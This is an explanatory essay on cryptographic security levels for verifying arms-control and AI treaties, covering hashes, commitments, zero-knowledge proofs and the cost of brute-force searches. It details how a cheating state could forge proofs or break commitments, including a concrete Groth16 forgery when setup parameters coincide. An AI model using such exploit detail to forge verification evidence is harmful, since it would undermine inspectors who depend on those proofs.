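# Security levels for treaty verification cryptography: what 80, 112 and 128 bits would cost a state to break

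## What a security level in bits means

A security level measures how much computing an attacker needs to break a cryptographic system. Cryptographers state it in bits, most often 80, 112 or 128. The measure is useful to anyone choosing a cipher, but it is especially important for treaties. Two states that distrust each other could use cryptography to verify an agreement that controls arms or limits AI. The declaring state would publish sealed declarations and mathematical proofs about their contents, and the inspecting state would check the proofs without seeing the secrets. Either state might cheat, and it might have a national budget and professional codebreakers to draw on.

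### Counting work in powers of two

A system has a security level of k bits if the best known attack needs about 2^k basic operations, usually single evaluations of a cipher or of a hash function (a kind of digital fingerprint, explained below). An attack that takes a million operations corresponds to a level of about 20 bits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, in *Universal security*, define the level in the same way, as effort "in some agreed upon unit", and the choice of unit matters a good deal.

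The scale is logarithmic, so each extra bit doubles the work. Lenstra's *Key Lengths* gives the general rule that a system with m more bits is 2^m times harder to attack, other things being equal, so a designer who wants x times the protection adds log2(x) bits. Ten bits multiply the work by 1,024, or about a thousand, which makes it easy to convert bits to operations by hand. For 80 bits, 2^80 = (2^10)^8, which is about (10^3)^8, or 10^24 operations. A more precise value is 1.2 × 10^24. For 128 bits, 2^128 = (2^10)^12 × 2^8, which is about 10^36 × 256, or 2.6 × 10^38. The true figure is 3.4 × 10^38, so the shortcut is about a quarter too low, an error of less than half a bit.

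The steps between the usual levels are larger than they look. If a machine could perform 2^80 operations in one second, it would need 136 years for 2^112 and about nine million years for 2^128.

Bits also measure the length of keys and hashes, which can differ from their security level. Lenstra points out that an 80-bit cipher key, a 160-bit hash and a 1,024-bit RSA number may all offer comparable security. RSA is a public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. Lenstra and colleagues describe practitioners who combine a 256-bit cipher, a 512-bit hash and 512-bit RSA and believe the combination offers 256 bits of security. But researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999.

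### Hash functions, preimages and collisions

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called the hash. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) lists the properties that make it useful: the same message always yields the same hash, a small change in the message changes the hash drastically, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a message. SHA-256, a common example, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a national inventory.

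A preimage is an input that produces a given hash. An attacker can do no better against a sound hash function than try inputs one at a time. Each try has a one in 2^n chance of matching a given n-bit hash, so the search takes about 2^n evaluations. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Finding one takes only about 2^(n/2) evaluations, because the attacker can choose both inputs freely.

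Finding a collision takes about half as many bits of work as the hash has bits of length, for the same reason that among 23 people there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. The 23 people form 253 pairs, and any pair might match. Suppose a toy hash function has 16-bit outputs, which gives 65,536 possible values. An attacker does 8 bits of work by hashing 2^8, or 256, different messages and keeping the results. These form 32,640 pairs, each with a one in 65,536 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is about one half. Galbraith's *Security levels in cryptography* gives the probability of at least one match among t random samples from r possible values as roughly 1 − exp(−t²/2r). For the toy function, that is 39 percent after 256 messages, and it passes 50 percent at 302. An attacker who needed a preimage of one particular hash would have a 0.4 percent chance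 of finding it after the same 256 tries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standards that American federal agencies follow. According to a draft for NIST, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a hashing method whose users can choose the output length needs at least 256 bits of output for 128 bits of security against collisions, but only 128 bits for the same security against preimages.

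Finding a second preimage, which is a different input with the same hash as one already fixed, also takes about 2^n operations. Philippe and colleagues give the correct work figures in their text, but their glossary defines collision resistance as resistance to this harder task. Barker and Barker's definition, under which the attacker may pick any two distinct inputs, suits a treaty better because a state that intends to cheat can write both versions of its declaration before it publishes anything. Someone who relied on the glossary would think a 256-bit hash gives 256 bits of protection against this attack, when it gives 128.

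### Commitments

A commitment is a short value that fixes a declaration now and lets the declaring state reveal it later. In the simplest construction, the declaring state hashes its declaration together with a long random number and gives the hash to the inspecting state. To open the commitment, it releases the declaration and the random number, and the inspecting state recomputes the hash.

Such a commitment must be binding, so that its maker cannot change the content afterwards, and hiding, so that its recipient cannot read the content before the maker opens it. The declaring state would attack binding by finding a collision, while the inspecting state would attack hiding by searching for the input behind the hash. A 256-bit hash therefore gives 128 bits of security for binding and up to 256 bits for hiding.

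The length of the hash sets only an upper limit on this security, because the recipient need not try arbitrary inputs. Suppose the sealed message reads "this site holds N warheads" and everybody knows that N is below a thousand. Without the random number, the inspecting state could hash all thousand versions and see which one matches, which is ten bits of work whatever the length of the hash. The random number makes the input unguessable, provided the number is long and truly random.

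### Succinct proofs and soundness error

A commitment fixes data but does not show that the data comply with any rule. To show compliance, a state could add a succinct proof, which is a short, quickly checked proof that it carried out a computation on hidden data correctly. For example, the state might prove that the warhead counts in two hundred sealed declarations total less than the treaty limit. The main families of succinct proofs are SNARKs and STARKs.

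Many of these systems rely partly on random spot checks, which a false proof can survive by luck. The soundness error is the probability that one attempt to prove a false statement succeeds. If a design forces any false proof to contain errors in at least half of its positions, one randomly placed check misses them with probability at most 1/2, and 80 independent checks all miss with probability at most 2^−80. Cryptographers also call this 80 bits, though here the number describes a probability of success rather than an amount of computation. A cheater who must answer a live questioner gets only one attempt, and a faster computer does not improve the odds.

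Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024) report in *Bit Security* that designers usually regard 80 bits as more than acceptable for statistical security, which holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Where security depends on the attacker's limited computing power, designers ask for 128 bits or more, partly to leave room for better attacks. The 80-bit figure does not apply to every proof system. Many proofs use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the live questioner with a hash function, so a cheater can retry in private until an attempt succeeds. If each try has a 2^−80 chance of success, the cheater can expect to need about 2^80 tries.

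### What one operation costs

Two systems with the same security level are equally hard to break only if their basic operations take the same amount of computation. Comparing ciphers with hash functions is fairly safe, since both run at similar speeds on similar hardware. But for elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many digital signatures, the basic operation is adding two points on the curve, and Lenstra and colleagues allow for this to be up to 2^10 times slower than one cipher or hash evaluation. The best general attack on a 160-bit curve takes about 2^80 point additions, so its level is between 80 and 90 bits when counted in hash evaluations. At the upper end, the attack would take about a thousand times as much computation as a level of 80 suggests.

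Experts assign different security levels to the same system. Barker and Barker list RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus at 112 bits. Lenstra and colleagues, who extrapolated from measured factoring times and ordinary software speeds, put it at 106 bits, which means 1/64 as much work to break. Galbraith argues that an estimate should also account for storage and access to it, which a bare count of operations leaves out.

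Barker and Barker write for NIST that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have called the single number into question. They also give a scale of categories, each defined by a concrete task. Breaking a Category 1 system is at least as hard as finding the key of a cipher with a 128-bit key, and breaking a Category 2 system is at least as hard as finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function. Both tasks count as 128 bits on ordinary computers, but the second ranks as stronger on this scale, which takes quantum computers into account. Bits remain useful for arithmetic about attacks, but a difference of two or three bits between unlike systems means little.

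### A claim about the best known attack

A security level describes the best publicly known attack. Nobody has proved that breaking SHA-256 or a standard cipher takes as much work as its level implies. Lenstra separates two ways protection erodes. Cheaper computers lower the price of an attack without changing the level. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with 56-bit keys that the US government published in 1977, still had a level of about 56 bits in 1998, although by then a $130,000 machine could find a key in days. A better method of attack lowers the level itself. The older hash function SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so it should offer 80 bits of security against collisions. Researchers found shortcuts and produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash, and Barker and Barker now put the function below 80 bits for digital signatures.

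A published level is thus an upper limit, and someone may already have an unpublished attack that lowers it. An unusually clear example came at the end of 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and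 that its chief technology officer declined to name the algorithms.

For some months, then, two companies and at least one government knew that certain systems were weaker than the published figures implied. The damage to treaty cryptography may be limited. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Those standards include a signature scheme built from the SHA-2 and SHAKE hash functions, so the companies' statement is some evidence that these hash functions remain secure. It is not proof, and a state on the other side of a treaty would have little reason to announce an attack it had found itself.

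### Doing part of the work

Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 operations, and finding the right one takes half of that on average. An attacker who stops early, after a fraction f of the full search, succeeds with probability f. Preimage searches behave in nearly the same way when f is small. The work divided by the chance of success stays constant, and for search problems Micciancio and Schultz-Wu take the logarithm of that ratio as the standard definition of bit security.

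Collision searches are less forgiving to the impatient. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hashes, so an attacker who does a fraction f of the 2^(n/2) evaluations finds a collision with probability of only about f²/2. A tenth of the work buys half a percent, and a thousandth buys one chance in two million. Two targets that both have a level of 128 bits can therefore look quite different to an attacker who falls short:

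| Operations performed | Chance of finding a 128-bit key | Chance of a collision in a 256-bit hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2^80 | 2^−48 (1 in 281 trillion) | 2^−97 |
| 2^100 | 2^−28 (1 in 268 million) | 2^−57 |
| 2^110 | 2^−18 (1 in 262,144) | 2^−37 (1 in 137 billion) |
| 2^120 | 2^−8 (1 in 256) | 2^−17 (1 in 131,072) |

Because the chance of finding a collision grows roughly with the square of the work, dividing the search among teams that don't share results also makes success less likely. If a thousand teams each do a thousandth of a collision search and never compare results, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 2,000, compared with 39 percent if they pool their results.

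Galbraith thinks that small chances are the real reason for 128-bit keys. Nobody seriously fears an attacker who performs 2^128 operations, but it is sensible to worry that one who performs 2^80 will get lucky, and a 128-bit key keeps the probability of that down to 2^−48. Galbraith applies the same reasoning to elliptic curves and reaches a conclusion, labelled controversial in the lecture, that a 206-bit curve would be enough where standard practice calls for 256 bits, because the general attack on a curve is a kind of collision search. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the attacker stops at 2^80. An attacker who reached 2^100 point additions would break a 206-bit curve with a probability of about one in 128.

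That assumption is hard to justify in a treaty. The other side cannot detect a failed search run in a government's own computing centre, so a state loses only money by trying and may accept odds that would deter a criminal. The questions to settle are how many operations a state could buy, and which security level would leave it without a worthwhile chance of success even if it knew a better attack than any publicly known.

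## Listing what a cheating state would have to compute

A treaty system contains several targets that take different amounts of computation to break, so it has no single security level. A reviewer therefore has to begin by listing what each state could compute that would help it cheat, how long it would have, and what one success would be worth. Few people disagree about what the opponent would be like. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect well-resourced states to try to subvert verification, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want methods that work even when a state is determined to hide a violation. Three published designs provide examples for this list. Two deal with nuclear weapons and one with trained AI models, and only the AI design gives a security level in bits.

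### A sealed map of North Korea

A full list of its nuclear sites would show an attacker what to target, so North Korea has little reason to hand one over at the start of talks. Philippe and colleagues propose an escrow in which it would commit to the complete list first and reveal it site by site as the talks advance. They lay a grid over the country with one point per minute of latitude and longitude, which gives 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200 points, although they expect only 100 to 200 real sites. Every point becomes a leaf of a Merkle tree, in which each node above the leaves holds the hash of the two nodes below it. The hash at the top, called the root, commits North Korea to the whole map, including the empty places.

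To open one leaf, North Korea reveals the leaf's contents and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up to the root. The tree has 18 levels below the root, so an opening needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with SHA3-256, the function that Philippe and colleagues use in their illustrations. They give the usual estimates for an n-bit hash, 2^(n/2) evaluations for a collision and 2^n for a preimage, and mention hashes of 256 and 512 bits, but they don't set a required security level.

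North Korea would cheat by finding a collision. It could prepare two versions of a leaf with the same hash, one empty and one describing a storage bunker, and decide later which to show. It could also search for a collision at the root, between two complete maps, with about the same computation per attempt. A root collision would probably be less useful, because the first opening of any site reveals both hashes directly below the root and so commits North Korea to one map. With a leaf collision, it can wait to choose until inspectors ask about that leaf.

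Either way, North Korea has to find the collision before it publishes the root. Afterwards it would need a second preimage, which takes about 2^256 evaluations. Philippe and colleagues conclude that a newly discovered collision attack would endanger past declarations only if it also produced second preimages. This is right if North Korea learned of the attack after it published, but if its codebreakers had the attack earlier, it may already be able to open the root to two different declarations. If a hash function comes into doubt, Philippe and colleagues would regenerate the commitments with a new combination of functions. That helps with binding from then on but not with secrecy, because the inspecting state still has the old commitments.

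The inspectors can limit how long North Korea has to search for a collision. Each leaf contains a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors, who supply theirs to make sure that the commitment is fresh. North Korea cannot usefully start searching until the inspectors' number arrives, so if it arrives a week before the root is due, North Korea has a week to search. The inspectors' number has to come before the data in dispute, because a hash function such as SHA-256 processes its input in order. If the number came last, North Korea could find two colliding beginnings in advance, and they would still collide after the same number was added to both.

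Each leaf also holds the hash of an inner message, which contains warhead counts and plutonium quantities for later release. Philippe and colleagues describe the two random numbers as part of the outer message, but the inner one needs them too. The inspectors' number prevents North Korea from preparing a collision between two inventories years in advance, and North Korea's number prevents inspectors from guessing the counts as soon as they have opened the outer message.

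Guessing is generally the inspecting state's main attack. Most leaves are empty and the coordinates are public, so little in a leaf is hard to guess except North Korea's random number. A 64-bit random number would limit hiding to roughly 64 bits, however long the hash was. The inspecting state can also spend a long time guessing. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, suggested that nuclear states commit to their current arsenals so that the records could support a future treaty. Such a commitment might stay sealed for a generation.

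For declarations that a state renews periodically, Philippe and colleagues add a digital signature that also covers the previous commitment, so that the state cannot disown its earlier declarations. The signing key is another target, because an inspecting state that recovered it could forge a declaration and then accuse the other state of breaking it.

### A passport for every warhead

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, replace the occasional declaration with a running record. Whenever a warhead moves or a crew services it, its owner adds a row to the warhead's "passport" and sends the other state a commitment to the row, with a proof that the row follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. These rules cover things like permitted sites, the order of operations and travel times. In one of their examples, a Russian rail shipment must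 take between 72 and 80 hours. When a blizzard delays the train, Russia has to flag an exception and explain it.

The owner hashes each field of the row with its own random value and builds a small Merkle tree from the hashes. At agreed intervals, the other state can ask to see particular fields. The hash joins the outputs of the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94, because neither government would rely on a function that only the other had chosen. A useful collision therefore has to work for both functions at once.

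Perry and Zhukov use Groth16, a SNARK with very short proofs. The rules turn into about 23 million constraints, equations that the hidden data must satisfy. On a server with 64 GB of memory, their prototype took about four and a half minutes to prepare the inputs and just under 33 minutes to produce a proof. The recipient gets 384 bytes and checks them in under 25 milliseconds.

Perry and Zhukov never assign a value to λ, the security level in their definitions, and their appendices list sites, statuses and rules but no cryptographic parameters. They also don't name the elliptic curve used for Groth16, but the proof size suggests one with 381-bit coordinates, such as the widely used BLS12-381. A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, which take eight coordinates when written out in full. The proof is 384 bytes, so each coordinate takes 48 bytes, enough for 381 bits. A proof on a 254-bit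 curve would take 256 bytes.

The appendices are more useful for assessing secrecy. The American rules draw on 15 location entries, 6 statuses and 38 operations, which makes 3,420 combinations, or less than 12 bits. Without the random values, the inspecting state could work out any one of these fields by computing at most 38 hashes. It would often have the right hash to test against, because a state that opens one field must also supply the hash of the neighbouring field, which may still be closed.

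Each state derives all its random values from one long-term key. A pseudorandom function takes the key, the record number and the field number and produces a value that looks random. The inspecting state needs this value to check an opened field, so every opening gives it a sample on which to test guessed keys. Perry and Zhukov calculate storage for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years, which comes to about 110 million records. If the key is 128 bits long, a single search of at most 2^128 steps would find it and open the entire archive, even though the joined hash is 512 bits long. A new key every year would at least split the archive into 30 targets.

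The records also lack a random number from the inspectors, which the North Korean escrow includes. A state could start looking for collisions as soon as the two sides had agreed on the format, or earlier if it guessed the format correctly.

Groth16 adds a different kind of target, the secret random numbers used to compute the system's public parameters. zkSecurity explains in *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* that anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which several participants contribute randomness in turn, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. This suits two hostile states fairly well, since each has to trust only itself. Perry and Zhukov mention a trusted setup but do not describe a ceremony.

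Even after a perfect ceremony, a state could attack the public parameters. They contain known curve points multiplied by the secret numbers, and recovering those numbers means solving a discrete logarithm problem. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, call this an "on-setup" attack. After one long computation, the attacker can forge proofs on ordinary computers for as long as the parameters stay in use. The paper describes the attack for quantum computers, but any other way of solving the problem would have the same result.

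A state can lie about where a warhead is without forging a proof. It can commit to a false row that obeys the rules and give a valid proof for it. Only inspections, satellites or spies can catch that lie. A forged proof helps when the recorded history itself breaks a rule, for example when a shipment took 300 hours and the owner does not want to flag it. The commitment still binds the owner to the 300 hours, and a later request for the time fields would expose the violation, so a careful cheater would also want a collision.

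The joined hash does not protect the proofs, because both governments would still depend on a single curve and a single set of parameters. It would let each government choose its own hash function, but would add considerable proving time. Perry and Zhukov also suggest Poseidon, a hash function that needs about 4,050 constraints for a task that takes 826,000 with SHA-256. Switching to it would save most of the proving time, but the commitments would then depend on a function that cryptographers have studied for far fewer years.

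### A test for a trained AI model

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into checking what states declare and finding what they do not declare. zkLLMPoT, a system from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), helps with the first task by letting a developer prove how a language model scores on a test without revealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The auditor fixes the measure and the passing range, and then the developer commits to the weights. The auditor sends the test data only after that, so the developer cannot prepare for the test. The developer then runs the model on the data and proves the score.

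Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate benchmarks of each model's operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof could take longer.

Liang and colleagues put the security at about 127 bits, based on three error terms. They calculate the first from the steps of the proof. The weakest step lets a false claim through with a probability below 2^−220, and none of the four models they analysed needs more than 1,926 such steps, so the total for this term is below 2^−209. They assume the other two terms, 2^−128 for an error in opening the commitments and 2^−128 for the chance that the developer solves a discrete logarithm. These two add up to 2^−127, so the 127-bit figure is the assumed strength of the curve less one bit.

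The chance of solving a discrete logarithm also depends on how long the attacker computes, and Liang and colleagues give no running time for their 2^−128. The best general attack on a curve group with about 2^255 elements is a collision search, which succeeds with a probability of about 2^−96 after 2^80 point additions. That probability is still negligible, but it is four billion times larger than 2^−128. The figure of 127 bits describes the work for a full break reasonably well, but not the chance that a state with large computers fools the auditor.

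Liang and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which differ from the commitments in the nuclear designs. A Pedersen commitment combines fixed public curve points, called generators, in amounts that depend on the weights, then adds a random multiple of one more generator. The random multiple makes every result equally likely whatever the weights are, so the inspecting state cannot extract the weights from the commitment with any computer, present or future.

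Binding is weaker, because a developer who worked out the discrete logarithm between two generators could open any commitment made with them to more than one value, and so change the model after seeing the test. Babbush and colleagues count Pedersen commitments among the schemes open to on-setup attacks, since the generators are fixed and one computation is enough for all later cheating. The two sides should in any case derive the generators by a public procedure, because a developer who chose them freely could pick a pair whose discrete logarithm it already knew.

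They could also pick new generators for each audit and have the developer commit to the model again, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, before the test data arrive. The attacker would then have only hours or days to finish the computation, but the auditor would need another way to confirm that successive commitments contain the same model.

Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure while trying to learn what it can. An inspecting state could learn a fair amount this way without breaking any cryptography. One of their suggested audits measures how well a model predicts a single text, and an unusually good score suggests that the text was in the training data. A government could run this audit on documents it suspects its rival stole. The treaty would have to ration such audits, because longer keys would not prevent this use of them.

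### Forgeries that need no computing power

So far every attack on a proof has involved a very large computation. The forgeries that people have actually carried out took hardly any. A Groth16 verifier accepts a proof (A, B, C) if

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(V, γ) · e(C, δ),

where V encodes the public statement, α, β, γ and δ come from the setup, and e is a pairing, a function of two curve points that turns addition of points into multiplication of results. zkSecurity describes two blockchain applications whose developers skipped the final step of the ceremony, which left γ equal to δ. An attacker could then set A = α, B = β and C = −V. The factors with V and C cancel, both sides equal e(α, β), and the verifier accepts any statement at all. White-hat hackers removed about $1.5 million from one application before a thief could, and an attacker emptied the other.

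Competent teams have also made errors of this kind. The designers of the cryptocurrency Zcash destroyed the computers they had used in their ceremony, but Sophos' *zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) reports that the published transcript contained unnecessary elements that anyone could use to make false proofs. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* reports that a researcher using an Anthropic model later found a missing constraint in a newer Zcash proof system and wrote a working exploit.

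Babbush and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, backed their estimates of quantum attacks with a zero-knowledge proof. The security firm Trail of Bits then used bugs in the proving software to produce a proof of even better results without any scientific advance, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google has since fixed the software.

A state would look for such errors first because they take almost no effort to exploit. The security level matters only once reviewers have removed them.

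### Who gains, by when and how often

Babbush and colleagues sort attacks by how much time the attacker has and whether the attacker has to repeat the computation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of quantum threats to stablecoins, sorts them by the property that fails, listing later disclosure, changed commitments and forged proofs separately. A list of attacks on a treaty needs both distinctions, and it also needs to name the state that benefits from each attack.

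| What the attacker computes | Who gains | Time available | What one success gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision between two versions of a declaration | Declaring state | Until it publishes the commitment | One declaration with two meanings |
| Second preimage of a published commitment | Declaring state | Until it has to open the commitment | One changed declaration |
| One false proof, by repeated attempts | Declaring state | Until the proof is due | One hidden violation |
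| Secrets behind a Groth16 setup | Declaring state | While the parameters are in use | Every later proof |
| Relation between Pedersen generators | Declaring state | While the generators are in use | Every commitment made with them and not yet opened |
| Contents of one commitment, by guessing | Inspecting state | While the contents are sensitive, often decades | One declaration or field |
| Long-term key behind the random values | Inspecting state | While the records are sensitive, often decades | Every record made with the key |
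| The other side's signing key | Inspecting state | While others trust the key | Any number of fabricated declarations |

A forger has to succeed before the inspecting state accepts the proof. If somebody breaks the proof system in 2050, the proofs that inspectors checked in 2030 remain good evidence, provided the inspectors can show what they received and when. Keeping every proof takes little storage. At 384 bytes each, all 110 million proofs from 30 years would take up about 42 GB. Perry and Zhukov would let inspectors discard proofs after checking, reasoning that the owner can always regenerate them, but a proof regenerated after a break is worthless as evidence.

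Secrecy has no such cut-off. The inspecting state can store every commitment it receives and attack them all whenever better machines or methods appear. Even without better machines, a computer that runs for 30 years does about 263,000 times as much work as it does in an hour, which is a gain of 18 bits.

The declaring state can buy more hardware to meet a shorter deadline, so a deadline doesn't put a fixed limit on how much it can compute. To finish in one day what a single machine does in 30 years, it would need about 11,000 machines. It could then use the same machines for another forgery, paying only for electricity. A short deadline therefore raises the cost of the first forgery much more than the cost of later ones.

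A government would be willing to pay more to break a secret that is reused. A state that wants to hide 50 warheads, each with 20 recorded events a year, for ten years needs 10,000 false proofs. If every proof requires a separate attack, the state has to divide its budget by 10,000, but if all the proofs rely on one setup secret, it can spend the whole budget on a single computation, which raises the security level it can break by about 13 bits. The same reasoning applies to an inspecting state that wants the full history of a rival's arsenal when a single key protects all of it.

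A reviewer should therefore assume that a state attacking setup secrets, fixed generators or long-term keys has the budget of a major national programme and can keep computing for as long as the target stays in use or the secrets stay sensitive. A state searching for a collision in a declaration that contains a fresh number from the inspectors may have the same machines, but the reviewer can reasonably assume it has only a few days to use them.

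## Pricing a brute-force search

A reviewer needs the price of a single operation to judge which security levels a government could break in a few days, or in thirty years. The simplest attack to price is a brute-force search, which tries possible keys or inputs until one works. The calculation starts with a machine whose speed has been measured. Dividing its power consumption by its speed gives the energy per operation, and dividing its cost by the number of operations it performs in its working life gives the hardware cost per operation. Each extra bit of security doubles the total energy and hardware cost of the search.

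Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of a brute-force search, and even senior officials have miscalculated the effect. In June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a congressional committee about internet volunteers who had just found a 56-bit key, using 78,000 computers for 96 days. He said the same computers would have taken 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. The transcript is in *Overview*, the opening chapter of a book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group that was building a machine to prove such officials wrong. Eight more bits multiply the work by 256, so the search would have taken 256 times 96 days, or about 67 years. Crowell's figure was too high by a factor of about 100, equivalent to nearly seven bits.

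### The machine that broke DES

EFF designed a machine to break the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). An ordinary personal computer assigns ranges of keys to custom chips, each containing 24 search units. A search unit decrypts a short block of the message with one key and checks whether the result could be text. If not, it adds one to the key and tries again. Each try takes 16 cycles of a 40 MHz clock, so a unit tests 2.5 million keys a second and a chip tests 60 million. EFF planned 24 boards of 64 chips, for a total of 1,536 chips testing 92 billion keys a second. An average search covers half the keys and would take this machine four and a half days.

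The check must be quick, because the machine performs it on every key. If 69 of the 256 possible byte values count as plausible text, a wrong key produces eight plausible bytes about once in 65,000 tries. When a key passes, the unit uses it to decrypt another block, and only about one in 65,000 of these keys passes again. That leaves about 17 million candidates from the whole key space, few enough for the personal computer to examine.

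EFF's DES Cracker started on a public contest on 13 July 1998. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it began with 35,868 search units on 26 boards, and a 27th board later brought the total to 37,050. It found the key after 56 hours, when it had tested 17.9 quadrillion keys at an average of 88.8 billion a second. The 27 boards could have held 41,472 working units, so about one in ten was idle, probably because of the manufacturing defects that EFF mentions.

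EFF puts the number of chips at about 1,500, while Rambus' page on the designers' work, *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, gives more than 1,800 on 27 boards. That many boards can hold only 1,728 chips, but a photograph on the same page shows cabinets with 29 boards, which would explain the higher number. The difference doesn't affect the price calculation, which uses only the measured speed.

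EFF was lucky to finish in 56 hours, after searching 24.8 percent of the keys. Clayton records in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* that the volunteers who won the previous contest searched 88 percent. A cost estimate should use the average search, which would take 4.7 days at EFF's measured speed.

The project had a budget of about $210,000. Labour for design, integration and testing cost $80,000, and materials, including the chips, cost $130,000. Volunteers wrote the software. If the machine had run for three years, it would have found about 230 keys, at $560 each for materials or $900 with labour included.

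Brute-force search divides almost perfectly among machines, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the speed. EFF calculated that 333,000 of its chips would find a key in about half an hour, and gave $40 million as a "ridiculously high upper bound" on the price. Apart from quantity discounts, the cost per key hardly changes as the machine grows.

### How good were the paper estimates?

Cryptographers had been designing such machines on paper for more than twenty years. In *Foreword by Whitfield Diffie to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls that the first estimate, made when the US government proposed the cipher in 1975, was $650 million for a machine that would take a week per key. By the time Diffie and Martin Hellman published their analysis in 1977, the estimate was $20 million for a machine that would take a day. The estimated cost per key had fallen by a factor of 227, or almost eight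 bits, mostly because they had thought harder about the design.

The National Bureau of Standards, which was preparing to adopt the cipher, heard more reassuring estimates. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records that industry and government specialists concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not run before 1990. In another discussion the Bureau also reported, a participant put the cost at $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build such a machine.

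The most careful design came from Michael Wiener, an engineer at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory. His *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) specifies a chip down to its individual logic gates. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and the chip has separate circuitry for each round, like an assembly line, so it finishes testing one key every clock cycle. It would test 50 million keys a second, cost $10.50 to make and draw 0.45 watts. A machine with 57,600 chips would cost $1 million, plus $500,000 for development, and find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

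By Wiener's figures, a chip using 0.45 watts to test 50 million keys a second needs nine billionths of a joule per key. The chips would use about 90 kilowatt-hours in an average search, a few dollars' worth of electricity, so hardware made up nearly all the cost of a search in the 1990s.

Multiplying each machine's price by the hours it needs to find an average key gives 3.5 million dollar-hours for Wiener's and 14.7 million for EFF's, counting only materials for EFF's. EFF's machine, built five years after Wiener's paper design, was therefore about four times as expensive per key. Its chips were slightly faster than Wiener's, but each cost about $75, including its share of boards and cabinets, compared with $17 in Wiener's design. EFF was buying in small batches and says it could have cut the cost per chip by spending more on design. A state that ordered chips by the million would probably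 come closer to Wiener's price.

These differences give some idea of how uncertain the estimates are. Diffie's first estimate was eight bits above the published one, and Wiener's was two bits below what a small organisation actually achieved. The public record may also lag behind secret work. EFF described its machine as the first unclassified hardware of its kind, and guessed that the NSA was already on its fourth or fifth generation.

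Officials who called DES safe had based their figures on ordinary computers. Wiener calculated that one $10.50 chip could match 2,500 workstations of the time. An ordinary processor is built to run many kinds of instructions and does little in parallel, whereas a search chip holds as many copies of one small circuit as will fit. DES also shuffles individual bits, which is slow in software but takes only wiring in a chip. The advantage of custom chips varies from one function to another, but a reviewer who prices an attack from the speed of a laptop or a rented server may overestimate security by ten bits or more.

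### Reading a price off the Bitcoin network

The most useful price today comes from Bitcoin. Its miners use custom chips to hash slightly different inputs until one result falls below a target. The miner who finds that result adds a block to the public ledger and collects new coins. The miners' combined speed is called the hashrate. Nobody can measure it directly, because miners do not have to announce themselves, but anyone can infer it from the blocks.

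Bitcoin started with a difficulty of 1, at which a block took 2^32 hashes on average. The expected number at any later difficulty D, as Cook explains, is D × 2^32. The network resets D every 2,016 blocks to keep the average interval near ten minutes. The hashrate is therefore

D × 2^32 / average time between blocks in seconds.

Between 14 and 27 November 2026, Bitcoin's mining difficulty was 134.82 trillion and blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The formula gives 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second, or about 1,038 exahashes a second.

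The hashrate estimate needs a fairly long run of blocks because the time between blocks varies randomly. In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp calculated 4,470 exahashes a second from a single block when the true value was around 350. Over 2,016 blocks, the random error is about two percent.

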